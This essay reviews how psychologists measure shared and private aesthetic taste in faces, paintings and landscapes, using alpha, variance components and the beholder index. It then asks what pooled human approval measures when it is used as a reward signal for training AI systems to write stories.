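# Shared and private taste: how far people agree in aesthetic judgment, and what that means for rewarding creative work by pooled approval

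## Background: what it means to share a taste

Shared taste is the part of aesthetic judgment that people have in common, which leads some faces, songs and stories to please more people than others do. Private taste is the part that is particular to one person and lasts over time. Psychologists have tried for decades to measure each part by asking many people to judge the same things and comparing their answers. Their results now also matter for AI, because developers train AI systems to write stories and do other tasks by rewarding whatever a large number of people approve of.

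Suppose Ruth and Daniel read the same ten short stories and rank them from best to worst. Ruth puts a ghost story first and Daniel puts it eighth. His favourite, a quiet piece about a divorce, comes ninth on her list. Perhaps they like different things. Ruth enjoys dread, Daniel finds it silly, and each would give much the same ranking next week. Or perhaps Daniel read the ghost story on a crowded train with a headache, and would put it third if he read it again tomorrow. The stories may also be about equally good, especially if an editor had already picked them out of several hundred submissions. Each person's ranking would then have to come from slight preferences or the mood of the day.

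How close the stories are is a property of the set, not the readers, and is easy to overlook. In *Once More*, a study of how people rate faces, Hönekopp (2006) imagines a set of only two faces, Leonardo DiCaprio's and George Clooney's. Their average ratings would be high and nearly equal, yet many people would consistently prefer one of them. Measuring taste on that pair would seem to show that it is almost entirely private, while using a set that mixed film stars with people whose faces are deformed would seem to show that it is almost entirely shared. So any statement about how much people agree depends on the item range, meaning how much the things in the study differ in their average appeal. The philosopher Hume noticed something close to this in *Of the Standard of Taste* in 1757. He wrote that people grant that one taste is as good as another "where the objects seem near an equality",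 but forget the principle when somebody ranks John Ogilby, a minor versifier, as Milton's equal.

### Agreement, self-consistency and noise

An *item* is a thing being judged, such as a story, a face or a wine. A *rater* is a person who judges items. *Agreement* is how strongly two raters' ratings of the same items correlate. It is 1 if Ruth's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with Daniel's, and 0 if her ratings don't help predict his. *Self-consistency* is how strongly a rater's first ratings of the items correlate with her second ratings of them.

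Hönekopp defines shared taste as all the standards that let two raters agree, on average, to some extent. Private taste is all of a single rater's standards that produce replicable disagreement with the shared taste. In his example, the average rater gives Peter, Paul and Mary 3, 4 and 5 points for their looks, and Anne gives them 3, 4 and 7. Her two extra points for Mary are private taste because she gives them every time. If she had given Mary 7 one week and 5 the next, the difference would have been *noise*, which is variation in a rater's judgments that does not recur on a second occasion. One round of rankings from Ruth and Daniel therefore cannot show how much of their disagreement is private taste and how much is noise. To find out, they would have to read and rank the stories again.

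Agreement between raters means little until one knows how consistent each rater is with herself. Hönekopp gives the example of two raters whose ratings correlate at .40, when each rater's second set of ratings also correlates at only .40 with her first. The two then agree with each other as well as each agrees with herself, so a common standard would account for everything stable in the ratings. Real data include cases near this limit and cases far below it. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes a study in which people rated the same photographs twice on several traits. When they rated unfamiliar faces on gender, their self-consistency was .87 and their agreement .79, which left hardly any room for private standards. For dominance the figures were .62 and .37, so the raters had fairly settled views on who looked dominant but did not share a good part of them.

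Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized a wider meaning of "noise" in their book on errors in professional judgment. *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book in strategy+business, lists the kinds they distinguish. Level noise is a difference between people in their average response, as when one judge generally gives harsher sentences than another. Pattern noise is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is one person's inconsistency, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Only occasion noise is noise in the sense needed for studying taste. Ruth's lasting fondness for ghost stories would count as pattern noise, but calling it noise would prejudge whether it is an error. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that noise is *unwanted* variability, and that variability is sometimes desirable. If two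 doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, but Ruth and Daniel can differ in taste without either being wrong.

Even careful work sometimes fails to separate personal taste from noise. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, analysed 317 million human judgments on texts, from short stories to mathematical proofs. They split preference into a part that a computer program can check, a part that people can put into words, and a part that people share but cannot state. They group the rest into a single term, "noise & personal preference". That is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to know how much of the *shared* preference escapes description. But this term combines passing influences on a reader's judgment, such as a headache, with lasting ones, such as the reader's character, and their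 data give no way to separate them.

### Liking, general liking and merit

Ruth might say that she likes the ghost story, that most readers would like it, or that it is good. She could easily accept one of these claims and reject the other two, but people often move from one to another as if they were the same. Many readers love some books they would not defend as good, and admire others they do not want to reread.

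In 1790, Kant distinguished judgments of beauty from judgments about what is merely pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains the difference with his example of Canary wine. If one person enjoys the wine and another does not, neither thinks the other mistaken. A good cook can say what will please, but this is knowledge of what most people enjoy, and the majority can't be wrong about that. Kant gave such judgments "general" validity and reserved "universal" validity for judgments of beauty. Someone who calls a thing beautiful claims to be right about it and expects others to agree, whether or not they do. On this view, a person who gets nothing from Shakespeare's sonnets is missing something, even if most people get nothing from them either.

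Many people deny that a judgment of taste can be correct. Some experimental philosophers, among them Cova and Pain in 2012, have challenged Kant's thesis with questionnaires that ask people whether it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which takes Kant's side, replies that the answers show how people theorise about their judgments, not how they make them, since people who say taste is all relative still judge music and furniture without hedging. This seems a fair objection to the questionnaires, but it also makes the thesis rather hard to test, because anything people say about their own judgments can be dismissed in the same way.

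Hume makes merit observable again by defining the standard of taste as the joint verdict of true judges. These are people with strong sense and delicate feeling who have practised, compared many works and rid themselves of prejudice. He does not settle for the view that, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, "all sentiment is right". The joint verdict is a kind of pooling, but he thought such critics rare even in the most polished ages, so it is very different from a poll of all readers. He also did not expect true judges to agree about everything. A man may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and Hume blames him for none of these preferences, which "can never reasonably be the object of dispute". Such preferences are essentially private taste, though a taste that holds steady from one week to the next may still change over a lifetime.

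Psychological studies of taste measure what each rater likes and, by averaging, what people in general like. They do not measure merit, and mostly do not claim to. Hönekopp told participants that there were no right or wrong answers and that he was interested in their personal evaluations, and he did not define "attractive". People can also show what they like in more than one way. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes experiments in which people rated how pleasing pictures were and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on screen longer, which the researchers took as a measure of wanting.

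High agreement would not settle whether a work has merit either. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, points out that people may share a preference because of something in the item or because of their common experience. People come to like what they have often seen. Raters who grew up on the same films may all like a plot, and their agreement could come more from having seen those films than from the plot itself.

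### How approval becomes a training signal

*Pooled approval* is a single score for an item, such as a book's star rating on a bookseller's page, made by combining many people's ratings, votes or choices. In AI, the best-known way to train a system on pooled approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RIVAL* (2025), a paper on machine translation, traces the main steps of RLHF to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, and credits Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 with showing that it worked in large language models.

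The procedure starts with a request, say for a story about a lighthouse keeper. A language model writes two versions, and a person picks the one she prefers. Other people do the same for other pairs. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which version people will pick. It gives each version a number, and the version with the higher number is the predicted winner. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its stories higher numbers. They can collect new comparisons on the adjusted model's stories and repeat the process.

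The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reward model saves labour. Training needs far more verdicts than people could give at reasonable cost, so the model learns from some of their verdicts and supplies the rest. Comparisons also work when people use a scale differently, because only the difference between two scores matters. It does no harm if Daniel marks more harshly than Ruth. But a comparison collapses all the criteria into one choice, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so it doesn't record whether a person picked a story for its ending or for its prose.

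Choices are usually turned into scores with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model assumes that each item has one underlying strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the proportions in the data, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls "human win rates". If 100 readers compare Ruth's ghost story with Daniel's divorce story and 60 choose the ghost story, the reward model learns to predict 60 per cent. That figure could come from 60 readers who would always choose the ghost story and 40 who never would, or from 100 readers who all lean slightly towards it but waver from day to day. The reward model gives the two stories the same scores in either case.

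Spangher and colleagues write that developers now improve models primarily with verifiers (programs that check an answer), rubrics (lists of criteria that a language model applies) and constitutions (written principles), rather than with human choices. Language models may also make the comparisons that people used to make. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a story-writing system whose reward model learned largely from the preferences of other language models. Several models voted on each pair of stories, and the developers kept only the pairs on which the vote was close to unanimous. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it would also remove from the training data any pair on which tastes divide.

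This matters more for a story than for a sum. If people approve of a wrong sum because the working is neat, somebody can redo it and catch the error, and a verifier can do so millions of times. There is no such check on people's approval of a story. Spangher and colleagues estimate that programs and written criteria can capture 85 per cent or more of shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, against 61 to 85 per cent in creative writing, humour and peer review. The difference is one of degree, since people also prefer some correct proofs to others, but more of the standard for fiction exists only in readers' reactions.

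*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, presents a benchmark of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, with factual mistakes, bad grammar and large differences in length screened out. It gives some idea of how reward models perform when there are no errors to find. Standard reward models agreed with the human annotators on 52.7 per cent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. According to the paper, reward models reach 95 per cent on an established benchmark of safety, factual accuracy and instruction-following. The 52.7 per cent figure rests on only four models, and two of them have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. One model that reasons in writing before it scores did much better, reaching 81.8 per cent in English, but two others of that kind stayed between 50 and 63.

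That successful model had matched the standard of a small panel. The annotators had eight hours of training, which included group discussion of their disagreements, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text. Their top grade, "suitable for publication", was a judgment of merit. Most pooled approval comes instead from people who choose what they like, and how far their likings overlap depends on what they are judging. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics found a good deal of shared taste in faces and landscapes and very little in architecture and artworks. If taste in stories is also largely private, what does an average of approvals measure, and what does training on it produce?

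## How shared taste, private taste and noise are measured

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Psychologists who write that people agree about beauty usually cite Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from the theory of mental tests. A test with more questions measures ability more reliably, and alpha estimates how reliable the total score is. Researchers who study faces treat raters as the questions and a face's average rating as the total score. Hönekopp explains that alpha then estimates how strongly the averages would correlate with those from a second group of raters of the same size. Published values are nearly always high, and he lists many papers in which researchers concluded from such values that standards of beauty are largely shared.

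The conclusion doesn't follow, because alpha depends on the number of raters as well as on how much they agree. For *k* raters whose ratings correlate at *r* on average, and who spread their ratings about equally widely,

alpha = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Hönekopp gives the example of 80 raters whose ratings correlate with one another at only .10. The formula gives a reliability of 8 divided by 8.9, or .90, which most researchers would be happy to report. Eight raters with the same .10 correlation would give .47. A larger group gets a higher figure because the raters' individual differences mostly cancel out in the average, so even a weak shared preference becomes visible. The formula treats everything peculiar to one rater as measurement error, including preferences that she may hold all her life.

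*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* shows how alpha can overstate agreement between raters. Ten students rated how much the people in photographs looked like the students' own mothers or fathers. Because the students had different parents, they had little reason to agree, and their ratings of unfamiliar faces correlated at only .08. Alpha was still .48, and by the formula it would reach about .87 with 80 such students.

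Ordinary ratings of beauty can also have very stable averages when individual raters agree only moderately. For *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, researchers randomly split the raters of a set of images into halves 1,000 times. The two halves' average ratings correlated at .976, while individual raters correlated with one another at about .40, and a few went against the majority.

Alpha is the right measure for someone who only needs the average, for instance to know whether another thousand readers would put the same story first. But it is a mistake to infer individual preferences from an average. Hönekopp gives an example from evolutionary psychology, where some researchers propose that humans evolved a preference for symmetrical faces because symmetry is a sign of resistance to parasites. As evidence, they show that symmetrical faces receive higher average ratings. An evolved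 preference of this kind should appear in nearly everyone it would benefit, but the averages could favour symmetry even if many raters were indifferent to it. Hönekopp recommends that researchers count how many individual raters show the preference, which he found they hardly ever did.

### Comparing agreement with self-consistency

Agreement between pairs of raters does not grow with the size of the group, so it is a better guide than alpha. For faces it is typically between .3 and .5, according to a 1999 review by Thornhill and Gangestad that Hönekopp cites. Agreement this low suggests a good deal of private taste, unless raters agree just as little with their own earlier ratings, in which case the disagreement could all be noise.

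A rough way to allow for noise is to divide agreement by self-consistency. In the study of trait judgments, this gives .91 for the gender of unfamiliar faces, so the raters shared about nine tenths of what was stable in their ratings. For dominance it gives only .60. Each student rated a single trait, because someone who has just called a face attractive may be inclined to call it trustworthy too. Ten raters per trait is a small group, but Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues also report, in *The unique contributions of perceiver and target characteristics in person perception*, that judgments of character, such as dominance, depend more on who is judging than judgments of appearance do.

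The result depends on how long researchers wait before asking for the ratings again. The students rated 200 photographs, could take a short break, and then rated them all again in a new order. They hadn't been told about the second round, so they had no reason to memorise their answers. Even so, a student who remembered giving a face 6 might give it 6 again, and one who arrived in a bad mood was probably still in it half an hour later. Both effects raise self-consistency and so inflate the estimate of private taste, although they might be gone by the following week. Hönekopp waited a week between sessions, which is safer. Waiting much longer creates the opposite problem, because some people's tastes will really have changed and the change will be counted as noise.

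### Dividing the variance

Hönekopp used a more exact method from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics. It divides the total variance of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread, among its possible sources.

Suppose that Ruth and thirty-one other people rate forty stories from 1 to 10, then rate them all again a week later. The average of all the ratings is 5. One of the stories, a ghost story, averages 6, which is 1 point better than a typical story. Ruth's ratings average 5.5, so she is half a point more generous than a typical rater. From these averages, we would expect her to give the ghost story 6.5. She gives it 9 the first week and 8 the second, an average of 8.5. The extra 2 points are the best estimate of her private taste for that story. Each of her two ratings differs from 8.5 by half a point, and that difference is noise.

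Repeating this for every rater and every story gives four collections of departures, and the variance of each is a *variance component*. The item component reflects how much the stories differ in general appeal and represents shared taste. The rater component reflects how much people differ in overall generosity. The rater-by-item component reflects how far particular people like particular stories more or less than the first two components would predict, and represents private taste. The error component is noise. Ratings from two occasions can also show whether everyone became harsher in the second week, or whether one rater or one item shifted. In each of Hönekopp's three experiments as a whole, such shifts made up less than 4 per cent of the total variance.

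The calculation corrects for chance. Even if all forty stories were equally appealing, their averages would differ slightly, because the peculiarities of 32 raters never cancel exactly. The expected size of these chance differences is calculated and subtracted from the item component.

One round of ratings is enough to estimate the item component, but researchers need a second to separate private taste from noise. It is also best if every rater rates every item. If Ruth had read only the twenty most popular stories, her high average might come from the stories or from her generosity. The trait study's analysis of celebrity photographs included only those that every rater had recognised, because many standard measures need a rating from every rater for every item.

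### The beholder index

Hönekopp combined the components into a single figure, the *beholder index*:

beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

An index of .20 means that 20 per cent of the stable differences in the ratings, which exclude noise, come from private taste and 80 per cent from shared taste.

The table shows three invented groups of readers. In each group, the components add up to 10, and the raters are equally generous, so there is no rater component.

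| | Group A: shared 4, private 4, noise 2 | Group B: shared 4, private 0, noise 6 | Group C: shared 4, private 6, noise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | .40 | .40 | .40 |
| Self-consistency | .80 | .40 | 1.00 |
| Beholder index | .50 | 0 | .60 |
| Alpha for ten raters | .87 | .87 | .87 |

Two readers in group A have only shared taste in common, so their agreement is 4 out of 10. One reader's first and second ratings have both shared and private taste in common, so self-consistency is 8 out of 10. The index is 4 out of 8. Alpha for ten raters is 10 × .40 divided by 1 + 9 × .40, which is .87. Alpha can also be calculated from the parts. Private taste and noise together make 6, and averaging ten people's ratings shrinks that to 0.6, so shared taste is 4 parts of the remaining 4.6, which is again .87. Alpha doesn't depend on how the 6 divides between private taste and noise.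 A researcher who reported only alpha and agreement would therefore report the same figures for all three groups, even though readers in group B have no stable private taste and those in group C give the same ratings both times.

The index leaves out noise, so it needs to be reported with self-consistency. A group with shared taste 1, private taste 1 and noise 8 has the same index as group A, .50, but its readers barely agree with their own earlier ratings. The index also varies with the range of items rated, as does any measure of how much people agree.

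Some researchers square the agreement between raters and treat the result as the percentage of shared taste. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares such figures with ones derived from the beholder index. For the dominance of unfamiliar faces, shared taste is 14 per cent by squaring and 45 per cent by the index, and for gender it is 62 and 79 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to the difference between correlations and variance components, but much of it seems to come from the squaring itself. Agreement without squaring is already the shared portion of the variance. In group A, squared agreement is .16, yet shared taste is 40 per cent of all the variance and half of the stable part. Squaring gives the proportion of the variance in Daniel's ratings that one could predict from Ruth's, which understates shared taste because Ruth's ratings also contain her own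 private taste and noise. Even Hönekopp squares the typical correlations of .3 to .5 and calls the resulting 9 to 25 per cent unimpressive, which makes shared taste look weaker than it is.

Dividing agreement by self-consistency gave a shared part of 60 per cent for dominance, compared with 45 per cent from the index. The difference is probably partly because some people use more of the scale than others. If Ruth rates three stories 2, 5 and 8 and Daniel rates them 4, 5 and 6, their ratings correlate perfectly. The variance method still finds a rater-by-item component, because Ruth's ratings of the first and third stories are further from the average than Daniel's, and it counts this as private taste. Ruth may have stronger feelings about stories, or she may just like using the ends of the scale.

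### Whether generosity counts as taste

The rater component raises a similar doubt. Hönekopp imagines a rater called Jessica who consistently gives three faces 1, 2 and 3 points, while the average rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the faces in the same order. Perhaps Jessica only uses the scale more severely, in which case the 2-point difference doesn't reflect her taste. Or she may like all three people less. She and a more generous rater might both prefer Paul to Peter, but only the other woman would go out with Paul.

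He therefore defined two versions of the index. The first, given above, leaves out the rater component. The second counts it as private taste, adding it to both the top and bottom of the fraction. If the readers in group A also differed in generosity, with a rater component of 2, the first index would still be .50 and the second would be 6 out of 10, or .60.

The choice can matter much more than that. Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, had 99 people judge 120 faces, some for how masculine or feminine they looked and others for how trustworthy. For trustworthiness, differences between the faces accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variance. Differences between raters accounted for about 20 per cent when generosity was excluded and about 65 per cent when it was included.

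Evidence suggests that people who give higher ratings overall do so partly because they like the faces more. In one experiment, Hönekopp recorded how long people looked at each face before rating it. They looked longer at faces with high average ratings. People who gave higher ratings overall also tended to look longer overall, with correlations between .23 and .31 depending on the sex of the raters and the faces. One of the four correlations narrowly missed statistical significance. If generous raters merely used higher numbers, they would have no obvious reason to look longer. Hönekopp concluded that the first index understates private taste. But these correlations are weak, so differences in scale use could still account for much of the rater component.

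*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) provides the other evidence, from a reanalysis of Australian twins' ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces. Identical twins were more alike in generosity than fraternal twins, and the researchers estimated that genetic differences explained between 26 and 41 per cent of the variation in it. Because a general habit of giving high ratings might also be heritable, they checked their results using twins who had also rated the same faces on a question unrelated to beauty. After they removed the generosity that carried over from that task, the estimates for scenes and faces were still 27 and 29 per cent. They acknowledge that this correction cannot remove every other influence, such as a generally open personality.

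Most researchers now report the rater component separately and do not count it as taste. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, do this to be cautious. Whether it is the right choice depends on what the figure is for. A rater's generosity could well affect whether she reads stories at all, but it cannot affect which of two stories she picks, so the first index suits data that consist of such choices.

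### Comparing one rater with the average of the rest

Many studies of art and landscape report a measure called *mean-minus-one* rather than pairwise agreement or the beholder index. Isik and Vessel (2021), in *From Visual Perception to Aesthetic Appeal*, used it with 24 people who watched short films of landscapes and rated how intense an aesthetic experience each film gave them. Each viewer's score is the correlation, across the films, between her ratings and the average of everyone else's. The group's score is the average of the viewers' scores.

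This figure is higher than pairwise agreement whenever people agree to some extent but not completely. When Ruth is compared with Daniel, his private taste and noise lower the correlation as much as hers do. When she is compared with the average of many people, their peculiarities have largely cancelled and only hers remain. For raters who are alike in their agreement and in how widely they spread their ratings, the two measures are related by

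mean-minus-one = √(agreement × alpha for the other raters)

With ten readers from group A, agreement is .40 and alpha for the other nine is .86, so mean-minus-one is .59. As the group grows, alpha approaches 1 and mean-minus-one approaches the square root of agreement, here .63. Mean-minus-one would be the same in groups B and C because, like alpha, it does not separate private taste from noise.

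Mean-minus-one measures how closely one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's, so a reader who takes it for agreement between two people will think tastes are much more alike than they are. *Judgments of mathematical beauty are resistant to revision through external opinion* reports a score of .509 for mathematical beauty and treats anything above .5 as good agreement, which may be a fair description of one person's agreement with the average. In a large group, though, a score of .5 corresponds to a correlation of only .25 between two individuals, which is hardly good agreement.

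The individual scores can be more informative than their average. When people rated films of dance for *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, some had negative scores, meaning that they tended to prefer what the rest liked less. But a score doesn't show what somebody likes. Bignardi and colleagues, who used a version of the score that also leaves out the rater's twin, point out that two people with similar scores may strongly disagree. For example, Ruth's and Daniel's ratings could both correlate at .30 with the average, hers because she likes horror more than most people do and his because he likes domestic drama more.

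A low score can also come from careless rating, so Bignardi and colleagues excluded people whose repeated ratings correlated at less than .5. That is sensible in a study of taste, but it removes the noisiest raters, so the remaining ratings will be less noisy than an ordinary crowd's.

### How precise the estimates are

For years researchers published the beholder index without any margin of error. Hönekopp could give standard errors for the separate components, but in 2006 nobody had worked out how to calculate one for the index, which is a ratio. *Warm, lively, rough?*, which compared art history students with other students, gave no margins of error even for the components, on the grounds that variance estimates are usually not normally distributed and a standard error would misrepresent their uncertainty. It therefore could not test whether the two groups really differed, and it described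 its comparisons as purely descriptive.

In a newer study, Lavan and Sutherland had people rate 84 voices or 84 faces twice, with about 30 raters for each characteristic. They fitted a statistical model that estimates the item, rater, rater-by-item and error components together. They then obtained confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on many artificial datasets to see how much it varies. Shared impressions clearly outweighed private ones when people judged a speaker's gender, age or health from the voice. For attractiveness, the two intervals overlapped, so the researchers could not say which was larger.

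Each person must rate each item at least twice for researchers to separate private taste from noise, and more ratings make the separation more reliable. But averaging a person's repeated ratings before calculating correlations raises the correlations. In group A, averaging two rounds cuts the noise from 2 to 1. Agreement then rises from .40 to .44 and self-consistency from .80 to .89, though nobody's taste has changed. The beholder index stays at .50. Variance components are therefore a safer basis for comparing studies that used different numbers of rounds.

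The answer format can also affect the result. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that the shared component was larger when raters could only answer yes or no. An index from yes-or-no answers therefore can't be compared directly with one from a seven-point scale, even for the same faces.

Shared taste is hard to estimate without enough items, however many people rate them. In Hönekopp's largest experiment, 100 people rated 54 faces. The rater-by-item component had a standard error of 0.7 percentage points of the total variance, because it drew on 5,400 combinations of a person and a face. The item component drew on only 54 faces, and its standard error was 6.5 points. An earlier experiment of his had about a third as many raters but 77 faces, and the standard error of the item component was slightly smaller, at 5.7 points. A study in which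 ten thousand people rated ten stories would give very precise average ratings for those stories, but only a rough estimate of how far people share a taste in stories.

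## How much people agree about faces, landscapes, buildings and art

### Faces

A 2000 meta-analysis by Langlois and colleagues of how reliably people judge physical attractiveness concluded that "raters agreed about the attractiveness of both adults and children". Hönekopp quotes this as typical of researchers who treated reliable average ratings as proof of shared taste. He ran three experiments to find out how much private taste also affects such ratings. In each, raters first saw every face for two seconds to get a sense of the whole set, then saw each face again for five seconds and rated it from 1 to 7. They repeated the procedure a week later.

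In the first experiment, he photographed 77 white men and women recruited at continuing education centres in Münster, and 31 people rated the photographs. Two raters' ratings correlated at about .40, and self-consistency was .74. Shared taste made up 34 per cent of the total variance and private taste 33 per cent, so the beholder index was .49.

Hönekopp designed the second experiment to give private taste more scope. A third of its 60 faces were Asian, a third Black and a third white, and the 31 raters were a similar mix. He expected people to favour faces of their own race, which would add to private taste without making any group of faces more popular overall. They did, but only slightly, with faces averaging 3.5 from raters of the same race and 3.3 from the others. Agreement fell to between .31 and .34, and the index rose to .56.

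In the third experiment, 50 male and 50 female students rated 27 male and 27 female faces. Agreement was .42 to .43 and the index was .44. The index ranged from .37 when women rated men to .49 when men rated women, but Hönekopp attributes this variation to chance. Marcus and Miller had argued in 2003, on evolutionary grounds, that people should agree most when men judge women. In their study, strangers met in small groups and rated one another. Differences between the people rated explained 41 per cent of the variance when men rated women and 20 per cent when men rated men. Hönekopp's figures for the same pairings were 30 and 28 per cent. He suggests that their prediction may hold for bodies, which Marcus and Miller's participants could see and his could not.

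In all three experiments, about half of the stable variation in people's ratings of faces seems to reflect private taste. If a rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings also counts as taste, the index of private taste rises to .57, .65 and .57.

These results are compatible with what Langlois and colleagues wrote if "agreed" refers to groups. Cronbach's alpha was about .95 in the first experiment and .99 in the third, so the groups' averages were very stable. Hönekopp accepts that standards of beauty are widely shared, but says it is no less true that they are widely private, and that stating only the first misleads readers. To show how much individuals differed, he averaged each rater's two ratings of each face and ranked the faces separately for each person. Nearly every face received very different ranks from different people. In the second experiment, at least one person ranked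 the most popular face first, and another ranked it thirtieth out of 60.

The figure of one half depends on which faces are rated. When Hönekopp repeated the analysis with only the middle half of each set by average rating, the index rose to .84. When he used only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to .35. The wider range of faces raised the shared taste component from 0.13 to 1.26 but hardly changed the private component, which was 0.64 for the middling faces and 0.68 for the extreme ones.

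Hönekopp still thinks that "about half" is a fair answer for faces. He argues that people judge attractiveness mainly when they look for a partner, so a study should use faces that resemble the people they choose from. The ages in his sets varied about as much as the age differences between German spouses. His argument seems reasonable for faces, but it is hard to say what the equivalent set of paintings would be. Most people see only paintings that a gallery, publisher or website has selected.

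Later data on faces show similar levels of agreement. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets. In one of them, 2,501 people had rated the same 102 faces for attractiveness. A single person's ratings correlated at .59 with the average of other people's, which implies an agreement of about .35 between two individuals, within Hönekopp's range. Pham and Chikazoe (2026), in *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior*, asked 37 people in Japan to rank 80 male and 80 female faces. Average agreement was .29 for the male faces and lower for the female ones. The faces came from magazines and other printed sources, excluding celebrities. They may differ less in appeal than the faces of people in Münster, which alone would lower agreement.

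### Abstract paintings

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used Hönekopp's procedure to compare faces with abstract art. The raters were 95 women, most of them psychology students at the University of Vienna and none of them art experts. They rated how much they liked 100 abstract paintings and how attractive they found 100 male faces, then rated them all again a week later. To avoid a narrow range of items, the researchers had other people rate a larger pool beforehand and chose both popular and unpopular ones from it.

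About half of the women based their ratings on their own taste. The researchers told the rest to ignore it and judge what others in general would like. The table shows the percentage of the total variance due to each source, followed by the two versions of the beholder index.

| | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9 | 17.9 | 44.7 | 50.7 |
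| Private taste | 46.5 | 38.2 | 25.7 | 19.2 |
| Generosity | 13.2 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| Noise | 22.6 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 19.6 |
| Shifts between sessions | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Index without generosity | .74 | .68 | .36 | .27 |
| Index with generosity | .79 | .73 | .44 | .33 |

The women were almost as consistent in their own ratings of the abstract paintings (.71) as in their ratings of the men's faces (.80), but they agreed with each other less about the paintings (about .2) than about the faces (about .5). Private taste explained 46.5 per cent of the total variance in the ratings of art, and about three quarters of the variance that was stable and not due to differences in how generously the women rated overall. At one point Leder and colleagues mistakenly write that it explained around 75 per cent of the *total* variance.

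A narrower range of quality among the paintings cannot easily account for the whole difference between paintings and faces. The paintings did differ less in general appeal. In the own-taste group, the shared component was 0.46 for paintings and 1.18 for faces. But the private component was also twice as large for paintings, at 1.34 against 0.68, and in Hönekopp's reanalysis a change in item range had almost no effect on private taste. If the paintings had differed in general appeal as much as the faces, with the women's private tastes unchanged, the index would have been 1.34 / (1.34 + 1.18), or .53, which is still well above the .36 for faces.

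The wording of the questions might account for some of the difference. The women rated how much they *liked* each painting but how *attractive* they found each face, and someone can see that a man is attractive without liking his looks much. Asking how much they liked the faces might have brought out more private taste. Leder and colleagues also had no way to test whether the two indices differed by more than chance. Reassuringly, their .36 for faces almost matches the .37 that Hönekopp found when women rated men.

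### Guessing what other people like

One group of women guessed other people's taste in faces, and another group reported their own. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .98, which shows that the guessers knew the common standard very well. The guessers also agreed with one another more, with a shared component of 1.43, compared with 1.18 for the women who reported their own taste.

For abstract paintings, the correlation between the two groups' averages was only .64. Noise in the averages cannot explain this, because alpha for the paintings was .92 in both groups. The shared component was almost the same, at 0.46 in one group and 0.45 in the other. The index fell from .74 to .68 because private taste fell from 1.34 to 0.97, while noise rose from 0.65 to 0.79. It seems that the guessers set aside some of their own preferences and answered less consistently, but did not move towards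 a common standard.

Leder and colleagues offer two explanations. People may share very little taste in abstract art, or the students may have had too little experience of other people's taste in art to know what is shared. The guessers agreed with one another about as much as the other women did, but on a somewhat different ranking. This suggests a slightly different explanation, that the guessers shared some idea of what people like in an abstract painting, but it was only partly right about women like themselves. It may have been more accurate for the general public, since the researchers had asked about "others in general", not students in Vienna.

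The guessers also gave higher ratings, averaging 3.9 for paintings and 3.8 for faces, while those who rated by their own taste averaged 3.2 and 3.0. Most guessers apparently believed that other people were easier to please than the women in the study were.

### Landscapes and buildings

Edward Vessel and colleagues found in 2014 that people agree less about artworks and architecture than about landscapes and faces. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues made a larger comparison in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (2018). They measured preferences for images of faces, natural landscapes, building interiors and exteriors, and artworks, with different people rating each domain.

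Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated agreement from the study's open data to plan their own research on voices. The mean-minus-one score, which compares each person with the average of the rest, was .85 for faces, .60 for landscapes, .40 for interiors, .38 for exteriors and .31 for artworks. Squaring these scores gives rough estimates of agreement between two individuals of .72, .36, .16, .14 and .10, respectively. Individual scores also varied a good deal within each domain. The standard deviation for artworks was .17, so some people's ratings were almost unrelated to the average.

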